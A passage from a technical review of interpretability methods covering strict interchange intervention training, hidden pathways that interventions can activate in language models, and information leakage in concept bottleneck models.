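B counts against the high-level model only if that model is meant to include every part of the network that contributes to the answer. In the picture puzzle, the aligned quadrants are in an early layer, and the layers above them still have to recognise the digits and follow the pointer, so swapping activations in those layers should change the answer. In InterpBench, the high-level model is meant to include every contributing part, because it is itself a small transformer and each of its components has a counterpart in the trained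 network.

Geiger and colleagues described the relation proved in their zero-loss theorem as a "constructive abstraction" in Beckers and Halpern's sense. In a later account of the project, Gupta argues that this definition also covers interventions on the parts of the network that training left alone, so the theorem is true but establishes a weaker relation.

### The strictness loss

Gupta and colleagues' remedy, strict IIT, also swaps outside parts during training and penalises the network if the answer changes. For an outside part U, and with y_b as the correct answer for the base b, the added loss is

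L_strict = Σ over b, s of Loss( y_b, IntInv(N, b, s, U) )

In the example, swapping B gives b + 2s + 2 instead of 3b + 2. With squared error, the penalty is 4(s − b)², which is 36 for the pair above. The penalty disappears only when B stops varying with x, and A must then change from x to 3x to keep the ordinary answers right. The strictness loss therefore moves the multiplication into the aligned part.

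The full training objective has three terms:

L = w_task · L_task + w_IIT · L_IIT + w_strict · L_strict

The task loss and the strictness loss both reward correct answers, but Anders and Garriga-Alonso point out that the task loss encourages the network to use every part that helps, whereas the strictness loss encourages it to work without the outside parts. Gupta and colleagues kept the first two weights at 1 and set the third to between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. When they varied the third weight on four tasks, 0.5 worked best on average. Lower values left the outside parts with more influence, and higher values reduced interchange intervention accuracy.

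They also tried stopping gradients from flowing outside the circuit and freezing the outside weights, but according to Gupta, neither worked as well. This may be because the networks were small and started from random weights, so the outside parts kept adding noise to the activations that carried the signal.

### Sixteen tasks with a known answer

To test both methods, Gupta and colleagues needed networks whose correct structure they knew. They used Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Each compiled transformer served as the high-level model for a new, usually larger transformer that they trained from random weights. The components were attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLPs, which process each position separately. They matched each head in the compiled transformer with a randomly chosen head in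 the same layer of the new one, and each MLP with the MLP in the same layer. Any heads and MLPs left unmatched in the new transformer were outside parts.

The 16 main tasks included detecting spam keywords, removing consecutive duplicates and calculating what fraction of the tokens so far were "x". For each task, Gupta and colleagues trained one transformer with IIT and one with strict IIT, using the same settings except for the strictness loss. All the transformers reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on validation data. They then swapped each component separately and recorded how often the output differed from the correct answer for the base input.

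In the transformers trained with ordinary IIT, parts outside the intended circuit often had large effects. With strict IIT, the median outside part had no effect on any of the 16 tasks. The largest effect was 9%, in the model that calculates the fraction of x's, and the next largest was 4%. On 11 of the tasks, swapping any component inside the circuit changed the output every time. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ordinary IIT transformers "do not correctly implement the desired circuits" and that the strict ones do.

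The two groups differed only in the strictness loss, so this is good evidence that a perfect IIT score doesn't establish the fourth premise. It also shows that the problem arises in ordinary training, not only in networks designed to have it. But the measurement doesn't show how much the outside parts contribute to the output when nobody intervenes. If one part adds x and another subtracts it, swapping either one changes the output, even though their contributions cancel without the swap.

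Components outside a proposed circuit can affect the answers of ordinary language models too. Gupta and colleagues made the same measurement on GPT-2 small, using the circuit proposed for identifying who receives an object. Swapping a component inside the circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for one outside it, though some outside components had larger effects than some inside. These averages exclude the first layer's MLP, which the researchers who proposed the circuit had not studied and which changed the answer 99.9% of the time when swapped.

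### Constant contributions and combined effects

Strict IIT penalises an outside part if swapping it changes the answer, but the part can still contribute to the answer without penalty. The network in the example could end up with A = 3x − 98, B = 0 and C = 100. Every swap would then give the right answer, although the output would be badly wrong without C. C has the same value for every x, so it carries no information about the input, and A arguably still does all the computation that depends on x. But the strictness loss covers only inputs from the task. A part that is constant on those inputs may vary on others, so even a perfect strict score does not establish the premise about new kinds of input.

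Two other interventions help separate these possibilities. Mean ablation replaces a component's activations with their average over the dataset, and zero ablation sets them to zero. In the original example, C's average activation is 2, so mean ablation changes nothing, while zero ablation lowers every output by 2.

Gupta and colleagues ran both on the 16 strict models, and the table gives the results for five. The middle three columns show the largest share of outputs that changed when they altered a single outside part. The last column shows the accuracy when they set all the outside parts to their averages at once.

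| Task | Swap (%) | Mean ablation (%) | Zero ablation (%) | Accuracy, all at average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's so far | 9 | 9 | 43 | 0 |
| Fraction of opening minus closing tokens | 0 | 0 | 100 | 52.5 |
| Copying the input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 63.2 |
| Removing consecutive duplicates | 0 | 0 | 7 | 82.9 |
| Detecting spam keywords | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

Swapping or mean-ablating the activations of one component outside the intended circuit at a time had little effect, but zero ablation changed some outputs in eight of the 16 models. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the intended circuits may therefore not be entirely accurate. They also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable, because zero may be far from any value the component normally takes.

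The spam detector supports that second explanation. Swapping a component inside its circuit always changed the output, but setting one to zero never did. If zero ablation can miss components that clearly matter, its results for the parts outside the circuit are also doubtful. A constant contribution like C's would produce the same pattern in the other models without carrying any information about the input.

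The results in the last column are harder to dismiss. Setting all the outside parts to their averages left a mean accuracy of about 86% across the 14 classification tasks. Accuracy was lower on the two tasks with numerical answers. Gupta and colleagues point out that changing many components at once can push a network's activations far from their usual range, and that they counted a numerical answer as wrong if it moved by 0.05 or more. The strict tolerance accounts for only part of the drop. In the model that calculates the fraction of x's, only 28.9% of answers stayed within 0.1 of the original, even though 0.1 is a large error for a quantity between 0 and 1.

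At least some of the outside parts must still vary, either with the input or with the position in the text. If they were all constant, each would equal its own average, and replacing them all with their averages at once would change nothing. The effect of each part may be too small to change an answer by itself but large enough when combined with the others.

The outside parts may also back each other up. In the original version of strict IIT, each training step swaps only one outside part. Anders and Garriga-Alonso speculate that a network could get around this if two outside heads did the same job as the aligned head, and a later MLP compared the three results and discarded any that differed from the other two. Swapping a single outside head would then never change the answer. Their solution is to swap each outside part with a probability of 50%, so that the network can't rely on the others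 being intact. Gupta and colleagues used this method for 69 models that they later added to InterpBench. With ten outside parts, about one training step in 1,024 swaps all ten.

A more direct test of the fourth premise would swap everything outside the circuit in every trial, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did with circuits in language models. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes a version that swaps every connection between components outside the circuit, so information about the original input can reach the output only through the circuit. Strict IIT instead works on whole heads and MLPs, so even when it succeeds, it doesn't show whether a head does its job by choosing which positions to read from, by transforming what it reads, or both.

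### Attempts to train more models

The evaluation of strict IIT covers only networks whose training succeeded. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, give some idea of how often training fails. They needed more transformers with known circuits to train an automatic circuit finder, so they applied InterpBench's strict training procedure to 30 candidate programs. They reloaded each trained transformer and checked whether it reproduced its program's behaviour on held-out inputs. Eight passed, 21 failed, and one candidate did not compile within the time limit.

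A network that fails on held-out inputs may have overfit, learning its training examples without learning the general rule, or its training may have stopped before it learned the task at all. High accuracy on the training inputs would point to overfitting and low accuracy to incomplete training, but Tan and colleagues do not report this accuracy for the failed networks.

Incomplete training seems more likely, because the method is difficult to optimise. When Gupta and colleagues trained models on seven tasks for 20 passes through the data, the results varied from run to run, with a standard deviation that averaged about seven percentage points for ordinary accuracy, eight for strict accuracy and nine for interchange intervention accuracy. For some later models, they tried up to 3,000 passes. The original 16 models were trained until they scored 100% on validation inputs, so a network that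 fails on similar held-out inputs probably never reached that score. But this doesn't rule out overfitting, since a network that had memorised its training examples wouldn't reach that score either.

The failures provide little evidence about the parts that training left alone, because these networks gave wrong answers on ordinary inputs. The failures do show that strict IIT is hard to apply reliably, even to short programs and small transformers. Gupta doubts that the approach can scale, partly because the number of interventions needed to test every combination of parts grows exponentially.

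Many of InterpBench's 86 models also have duplicate circuits. Tan and colleagues set aside 48 models because their circuits duplicated those of eight models they kept, and one more because it was defective. They also added eight transformers, which passed a test of ordinary behaviour, but that test can't detect whether a network gets the right answers by using parts outside the intended circuit. Swapping all the outside parts together in these added transformers would better test whether strict training had kept the computation inside the intended circuits.

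## Internal states that only interventions produce

The fifth premise is that a network uses the same computation in runs with a swap as in ordinary runs. This may be false even if the network does all its computation in the aligned parts. A swap may create a combination of activations that the later layers never receive in ordinary runs, so their response to it may reveal little about how they normally work.

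### How a swap leaves the natural range

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that an intervention can push a layer outside its natural states for a class of input, even when the layer has only two neurons. Suppose those natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). One input gives the state (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first neuron's value from the first input with the second neuron's value from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Each neuron takes its value in ordinary runs, but no input of this class produces the two values together.

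If the natural states filled a square with sides parallel to the axes, no swap could produce a state outside it. Grant and colleagues prove more generally that swaps always produce natural states only if every value one neuron takes can occur with every combination of values the others take. Most networks probably don't meet this condition, because neurons that respond to the same input tend to vary together. Even the conjunction network didn't meet it, since its training update used a pair of values that none of its four inputs produces.

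Grant and colleagues then examined three common methods in language models with seven or eight billion parameters. Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two conditions to the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds the activations from a few features. Boundless DAS is a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. They compared the altered states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to form the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. They stress that this does not make the methods invalid, because some departures from the natural range are harmless.

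### Harmless and pernicious departures

A departure from the network's normal activations can be harmless if the later computation ignores it. For example, if the next layer uses only the sum of two neurons, changing their values from (3, 1) to (1, 3) has no effect on it. Similarly, if a later layer responds only to whether a value is positive, replacing 2 with 5 changes nothing, even if 5 never normally occurs alongside the other activations. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the researcher's claim. Swapping the 3 and the 1 changes each neuron's contribution to the sum, so it could mislead someone studying a single connection.

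Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or causes a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts. Their example is a small network that assigns an input to class A if the activations of three units sum to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two possible inputs. Mean-difference patching shifts the class B states towards class A by adding the difference between the two class averages.

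| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first input, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second input, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted states give the answer A, so the intervention appears to work perfectly. But the first state gives A only because of unit 3, which is inactive for every ordinary input. When that state is moved to the nearest point between the two natural class A states, unit 3 becomes inactive and the total falls to zero.

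An extended version of the network shows the delayed effect. It has a third class, C, and receives an additional signal from the context. After the same shift, the network still outputs A if the signal is below 0.75 but outputs C if it is higher. Without the shift, no signal below 1 leads to C. Someone who tested the intervention only in contexts with a weak signal would not notice the change.

### The dispute over dormant routes

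Researchers had already argued about whether such routes explain some successful interventions in real language models. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, begin with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden neurons, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The network uses only h₃. The neuron h₁ varies with the input but cannot affect the output. The neuron h₂ is always 0, although changing it would change the output. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping the value along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ changes these two neurons from (1, 0) to (3, 2). Since h₃ stays at 1, the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if h₃ had been copied from the source. The swap uses the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, much as the parasite feature used an unconnected gender neuron to change a verb.

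Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task of identifying who receives an object. They used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that earlier work had judged unimportant for the task. Swapping activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Swapping all of the layer's activations increased the preference by 8%.

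By contrast, the same three tests gave 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6% for a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. This direction's effect therefore did not depend on a disconnected part.

Makelov and colleagues' best argument that the problem is common comes from the shape of MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer turns 3,072 hidden activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations cannot affect the output. Some of these dimensions will vary with whatever information passes through the residual stream, and other directions can steer the output. Combining a direction of each kind should produce one that appears to carry the information, in any MLP layer between two components that exchange that information. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

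In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that natural activations usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. They argue that the test would reject h₃ itself in the three-neuron network. Removing the disconnected part of that direction lowers the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8, a loss of 80% of the effect.

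The size of this loss depends on scaling. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues use the shortened version. If the direction is rescaled to length 1, as the definition of the swap requires, the output is 5 again and h₃ passes. But the misleading diagonal then passes too, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both tests end up using it. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect and h₃ keeps only 20%. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails in this small network, but their 80% figure is not the best evidence for it. The GPT-2 test is more informative because many directions affect that layer's output and the two directions tested gave clearly different results.

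Wu and colleagues also question whether the swap succeeded at all. Swapping in the MLP layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They note that a shift in preference can look large when nothing important has changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure gives about 50%, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that supplies half of the necessary shift matters. In GPT-2, the model usually strongly preferred the right name before the swap, so the 46.7% shift was substantial.

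Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment is stronger. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed a recalled fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that fitting a direction this way can simply make it produce the other answer, and that it would probably fail on new facts. A conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), is more cautious, attributing the problem to "naïve approaches" and suggesting that the effect is strongest when a method overfits a small dataset. Geiger, who co-wrote Wu and colleagues' reply, is also an author of this version.

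Researchers still disagree about how to describe the three-neuron network. If we rotate its neurons, it can be seen as computing x − x + x, with the misleading diagonal carrying one of the copies. Wu and colleagues regard this as another valid abstraction of the same network. Makelov and colleagues accept that their small example allows this description, but think it unlikely that many MLP layers in a real model contain strong signals that almost exactly cancel. The MLP layer in GPT-2 is a counterexample to the fifth premise under either description, because its relevant contributions either are absent or cancel out in an ordinary run, and the swap creates an effect that the layer does not normally have.

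### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows in advance which successful interventions rely on a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore added such pathways to four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to seven billion parameters. Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·z − b)

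where z is the input to a later MLP layer, u is a chosen direction and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·z on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore exactly zero on all of these prompts, and the model's answers to them stay the same. An intervention can push u·z above b and activate the unit. By repeating the intervention with the planted units switched off, Liu and Chen could tell how much of the result depended on them.

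They planted four kinds of pathway. The first used new neurons, the second sent extra input to an existing neuron, and the third spread that input over 64 neurons. These three are called visible pathways below because they produce activity outside the usual range in individual neurons. The fourth kind, called in-range pathways, spread the input over 128 neurons and kept each within its usual range, so that only the combination of their activities was unusual.

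The models had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", or make a verb agree with its subject. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the altered models and counted a success as pathway-dominated if the planted units supplied more than half of the model's preference for the new answer. The table gives the share of DAS successes that were pathway-dominated, with ranges covering the three kinds of visible pathway.

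| Model | Gender, visible (%) | Gender, in-range (%) | Agreement, visible (%) | Agreement, in-range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95 | 17 | 0.2–7 | 7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 16 | 17–26 | 18 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 6 | 46–47 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 25 | 47–76 | 38 |

On the gender task, 81 to 100% of the successes ran mainly through visible pathways. DAS is optimized only for the right output and has no information about which pathways are natural and which are planted, so it tends to use whichever is easier. In GPT-2, the natural signal for verb agreement was strong, and DAS mostly used that rather than the planted pathway. Because Liu and Chen deliberately gave the planted units a strong effect, these figures show what DAS does when a convenient pathway exists, but not how often one arises in ordinary training.

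Measuring how unusual the altered state looks did not identify the false successes. Liu and Chen used AUC-ROC to score how well each method ranked false successes, which need the planted pathway, above genuine ones, which do not. On the gender task, two measures of distance from the natural states scored between 0.21 and 0.46, below the 0.5 expected by chance, because the false successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. One plausible explanation is that a small change can alter the answer through a sensitive hidden pathway, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger change.

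### Looking for the pathway downstream

Liu and Chen propose a test that looks at later layers instead. They first record the range of each later neuron on ordinary prompts that lead to a given answer. After an intervention produces that answer, they run the later layers again and force every neuron to stay within its recorded range. If the preference for the answer disappears, the intervention probably depended on activity that ordinary runs do not use. The score, called Hidden-Pathway Contribution, is

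HPC = max(0, M − M_clamped) / M_typical

Here M is the model's preference for its answer after the intervention, M_clamped is that preference when the neurons are held within their ranges, and M_typical is the median strength of preference on ordinary prompts. If M is 5 after an intervention, clamping reduces it to 1, and M_typical is 4, then the score is 1, which means the unusual activity added as much preference as the model typically has. The test requires no labels for which mechanism is genuine, and it is unaffected by harmless departures that never reach the later neurons.

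For visible pathways, this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 among successful interventions in every model. These high scores are partly by design, because the test clamps neurons to their usual ranges, which is well suited to finding activity outside those ranges. For in-range pathways, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

A stricter version first moves the later activations towards nearby combinations that ordinary prompts produce. It scored between 0.73 and 0.85 for in-range pathways on both Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen. But on the gender task it scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, both close to chance. Both versions cover only MLP neurons at the last position in the text, so they can miss a pathway that runs through attention or another position.

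### What unmodified models show

Liu and Chen also applied the test to the original models, without planted pathways, and flagged any success that scored above 1. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of the successes for any standard method, including full activation swaps, mean-difference patching and DAS, and in Qwen2.5-7B it flagged none. On these tasks, then, standard interventions rarely depended on pushing individual neurons outside their usual ranges.

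Results were more mixed for a restricted version of DAS, which cannot use the direction that ordinary DAS found or the directions in which the activations vary most. If the excluded directions contain the whole natural signal, any success must come from something else. When only one main direction of variation was excluded in Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS produced 2,232 successes over three tasks, and the test flagged none of them. Liu and Chen take this as a sign that the natural signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

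In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the test flagged 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded. These flagged successes, about 30% of the total, may rely on a wrong mechanism. They involved neurons that are active in ordinary runs but were pushed outside their usual ranges. Nobody knows the true mechanism in these cases, and the clamping may affect later layers in ways that exaggerate the score.

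A low score is also limited evidence. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of the false successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. The 0.8% figure therefore means visible pathways are probably uncommon in these experiments, but it provides almost no evidence about unusual combinations of ordinary-looking values.

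### Keeping altered states close to natural ones

One possible remedy is to penalise interventions for creating unnatural states. Grant and colleagues do this with the counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, they work out which values the high-level variables should have afterwards, then average the natural states of inputs that have those values. If a swap should produce "first pair equal, second pair unequal", for example, the target is the average state for inputs of that kind. With ĥ for the state after the swap and h_CL for the target, the loss is

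L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The total loss is the ordinary DAS loss plus a weighted L_CL.

In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small weight on L_CL reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. Grant and colleagues also tested a version of this loss that covers only the directions aligned with causal variables, using artificial activations with ten classes. Training on this version alone, instead of the ordinary DAS loss, reduced the distance in those directions from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was about 99.7% with the DAS loss and 99.9% with the modified L_CL. The alignments trained with the modified loss also transferred better to a different group of classes. Across 30 trained alignments, larger distances were correlated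 with lower accuracy, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy.

This usefully improves generalization, but Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance from natural states does not rule out a hidden pathway. The planted pathways also show this, since the false successes on the gender task were often the ones closest to natural states.

Liu and Chen penalized unusual activity in later layers. On the gender task in GPT-2 with visible pathways, this reduced the share of DAS successes dominated by the planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS had mostly switched to the natural mechanism. Restricted DAS, which could not use the natural direction, succeeded less often under the penalty, but 92–100% of its remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways. Such a penalty seems to help when DAS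 can use a natural mechanism, but it cannot be relied on to reject an alignment when no natural mechanism is available.

### What changes when the weights can change

All of these studies fit or apply interventions to a network with fixed weights. Liu and Chen edited their models to add the pathways, but did not train the weights afterwards. In a fixed network, an intervention can exploit a hidden pathway only if one already exists. IIT trains the weights, so it could create such a pathway or make it unnecessary.

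When a swap produces a state that no ordinary input produces, the task loss never tests the network on that state, so only the IIT loss trains the later layers to respond to it. The IIT loss rewards the right answer however those layers compute it. If the aligned part and the rest of the layer both contain traces of the inputs they came from, the later layers can detect a mismatch between them. They could then use one computation for ordinary runs and another for swaps, and still do well on both losses. The network described earlier, which stores three copies of its input and looks for the odd one out, works this way. Gradient descent could produce such a solution during IIT, and the DAS experiments show that optimisation will use a shortcut when there is one.

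But there is also good reason to expect the network to use the same mechanism in ordinary runs. Any input can serve as the source of a swap, so the lower layers have to store the variable in the aligned part during ordinary processing. The later layers have to learn to read it there. Once they do, using the same computation in ordinary runs is often simpler than maintaining a separate one. This effect is probably stronger in a network trained from scratch than in a pretrained one, which may already solve the task another way and could keep doing so.

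The fifth premise must hold if every swap produces a state that some ordinary input also produces, where the state includes everything the later layers receive. The later layers then compute the same thing they would for that input, so the swap cannot activate a hidden pathway. This requires that every state of the aligned part can occur with every state of the rest of the layer. IIT favors this separation because traces of other variables can cause wrong answers after a swap. But training for accuracy alone does not favor removing harmless traces, like the one left in the conjunction network.

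Whether a swap is unnatural also depends on which inputs count as ordinary. A swap can be unnatural for the training data but natural for the inputs a researcher cares about. In the picture puzzle, for example, swaps supplied the digit positions missing from training.

Training the weights therefore makes hidden pathways easier to create, but it may also remove the need for them, and the loss does not determine which will happen. Grant and colleagues, Liu and Chen, and the two sides of the GPT-2 dispute did not test networks trained with IIT, so their results cannot show how often IIT produces a hidden pathway.

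Researchers could adapt the downstream test to look for a hidden pathway. They could record the usual range of each later neuron in a network trained with IIT, then repeat the swaps with the neurons held within those ranges. A large fall in interchange intervention accuracy would be evidence of a hidden pathway. If accuracy stayed high, a hidden pathway could still operate within those ranges, so researchers could also train a classifier to distinguish swapped states from natural ones. If a powerful classifier could not do so on new inputs, the later layers probably could not treat the two kinds of run differently.

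## Concept bottlenecks and information leakage

A network trained with IIT can bypass its intended variables through parts of the network outside them or through hidden pathways. Concept bottleneck models seem to rule out both by design, because the label predictor receives only the concept values and so must use the concepts to predict the label. On this reasoning, a model that classifies a bird as a raven must have done so because of attributes such as black wings and a thick beak.

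The argument fails because the label predictor receives each concept as a number. The number for "black wings" can also carry other facts about the photograph, and the label predictor can learn to use them. Information in a concept's representation beyond what the concept's true value carries is called leakage.

### Training the two halves

How easily leakage arises depends partly on how researchers train the concept encoder g and the label predictor f. Koh and colleagues compare three schemes. Let x be the input, c the true concept values and y the label, with one loss L_C for concepts and another, L_Y, for labels. In independent training, both halves learn from the true concept values:

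g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y)

Sequential training fits g in the same way, then holds it fixed and trains f on its predictions:

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

Joint training fits both halves at once:

f and g minimise Σ [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) ]

The number λ sets the weight of concept errors in joint training. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network trained without regard to the concepts, and a very large λ approximates sequential training. Only joint training lets label errors change the encoder. With λ = 0.01, the jointly trained model misidentified the species in 19.9% of the bird photographs, compared with 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential training and 17.5% for an ordinary network. Joint training could adjust the predicted concepts to reduce label errors, which also makes leakage likely.

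Models also differ in whether they pass on hard or soft concept values. Hard values are 0 or 1, while soft values are either probabilities or logits, the unbounded scores that the model converts into probabilities. Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models pass on logits.

Some designs add a side channel, which carries information from the input to the label predictor without going through the concepts. Sun, Yuan and colleagues explain in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) that this recovers some of the accuracy that hard values lose, but makes the model harder to interpret and correct. Koh and colleagues note that with a side channel, nobody can change one concept in isolation. If a person corrects the wing colour, the side channel still carries whatever information it took from the original photograph.

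### A probability that carries a second fact

Leakage has a similar effect without any extra connection. Suppose a dataset contains four equally common species, and a trained encoder gives these probabilities for black wings:

| Species | Black wings, true value | Thick beak, true value | Predicted probability of black wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Crow | 1 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Sparrow | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |
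| Wren | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

Every probability rounds to the true value, so the encoder's concept accuracy is 100%. But a label predictor that uses a threshold of 0.94 can distinguish ravens from crows by the wing value alone, even though both have black wings.

A correct intervention can then produce a wrong label. Someone looking at a photograph of a crow sees that the wings are black and replaces 0.91 with 1. The new value is above 0.94, so the model changes its answer from crow to raven.

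### Leakage as mutual information

To measure how much a value carries, researchers use entropy and mutual information. The entropy H(y) is the average uncertainty about y, and with four equally likely species it is 2 bits, or two yes-or-no questions. The mutual information between a and y is the amount by which learning a reduces that uncertainty:

I(a; y) = H(y) − H(y | a)

The true wing colour leaves two possible species, so it carries 1 bit about the label. The predicted probability identifies the species, so it carries both bits.

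Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two scores from such comparisons. Writing ĉᵢ for the predicted value of concept i, they measure leakage about the label by

CTLᵢ = max(0, [ I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) ] / H(y))

For black wings, this is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. They measure leakage between concepts i and j by

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

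In the example, the true wing colour carries no information about the true beak thickness, because each wing colour occurs equally often with thick and thin beaks. But the predicted wing value determines the beak. If the model's beak value is exactly 0 or 1, the score is 1/√(2 × 1), or about 0.71.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the concepts together and ask how much the predicted values add to the true ones:

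I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

If black wings is the only concept, this leakage is 1 bit. If thick beak is also a concept, the true values already identify the species, so the leakage is zero by this definition. But the wing value still carries information about the beak, which Parisini and colleagues' scores detect.

A concept set is incomplete if its true values don't contain all the information needed to predict the label. Black wings alone is an incomplete set for the four species, and a model that used only the true wing value could be right at most half the time. Joint training then rewards the encoder for putting the missing information into the wing value, and small differences, such as between 0.91 and 0.97, reduce concept accuracy very little.

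Parisini and colleagues tested whether missing concepts increase leakage by removing a large share of the concepts from five datasets and training soft models at three levels of λ. Leakage rose in 14 of the 15 cases. Even with a complete set of concepts, a model still has an incentive to leak information if its label predictor is too simple to combine the concepts correctly. When they made the label a nonlinear function of the concepts but kept a linear label predictor, leakage rose in seven of nine cases.

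### The experiments of 2021

The first experiments on leakage used more direct comparisons. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) returned to the task of grading arthritis from knee x-rays and gave each model only one of the ten concepts. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, but the jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. The single value must have carried much more information about the grade than the concept it was supposed to represent.

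Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent and sequential training largely avoided this problem, since neither trains the encoder on the label. But in nine of the ten cases, their sequential models had slightly lower errors than the true concept gave. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) soon showed that sequential training can leak information too.

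In one experiment, researchers trained a model to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test data, so both concepts were false for every image. Their true values therefore carried no information, and the model should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The model might assign a low probability to a 9 being a 4, but that probability could still be higher than the one it assigns to a 0 being a 4. These small differences preserved some of the variation between images, and the label predictor learned to use it.

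In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, joint training compensated for an incomplete set of concepts. Each example had three independent coordinates, and the label was positive if at least two of them were positive. The model received concepts for only two coordinates. When these two agree, they determine the label, and when they disagree, the label depends on the third, so predictions from their true values can be at most 75% accurate. The joint model exceeded 90%, and each of its two concept values predicted the missing coordinate fairly well.

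Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model a spare value to hold the missing concept, but that value did not reliably come to represent it, and the other two values continued to leak information. They also tested concept whitening, which removes correlations between concept representations. The representations still carried information about each other's concepts, because uncorrelated quantities can be dependent.

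Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) give a geometric explanation of leakage in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*. Suppose a straight line separates the points where a concept is true from those where it is false. On each side, points with one label lie close to the line and points with the other label lie farther away. The concept's true value may be useless for predicting the label, but a soft value depends on the distance from the line, so it can reveal the label. In their version of this dataset, label accuracy was 49.5% with hard values and 85.6% with soft values.

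### A loss that never asks for a bottleneck

These results make sense given the training objective. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the concept loss rewards a representation for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, a representation could encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss. The encoder might discard the extra information anyway, but the training objective doesn't require it to.

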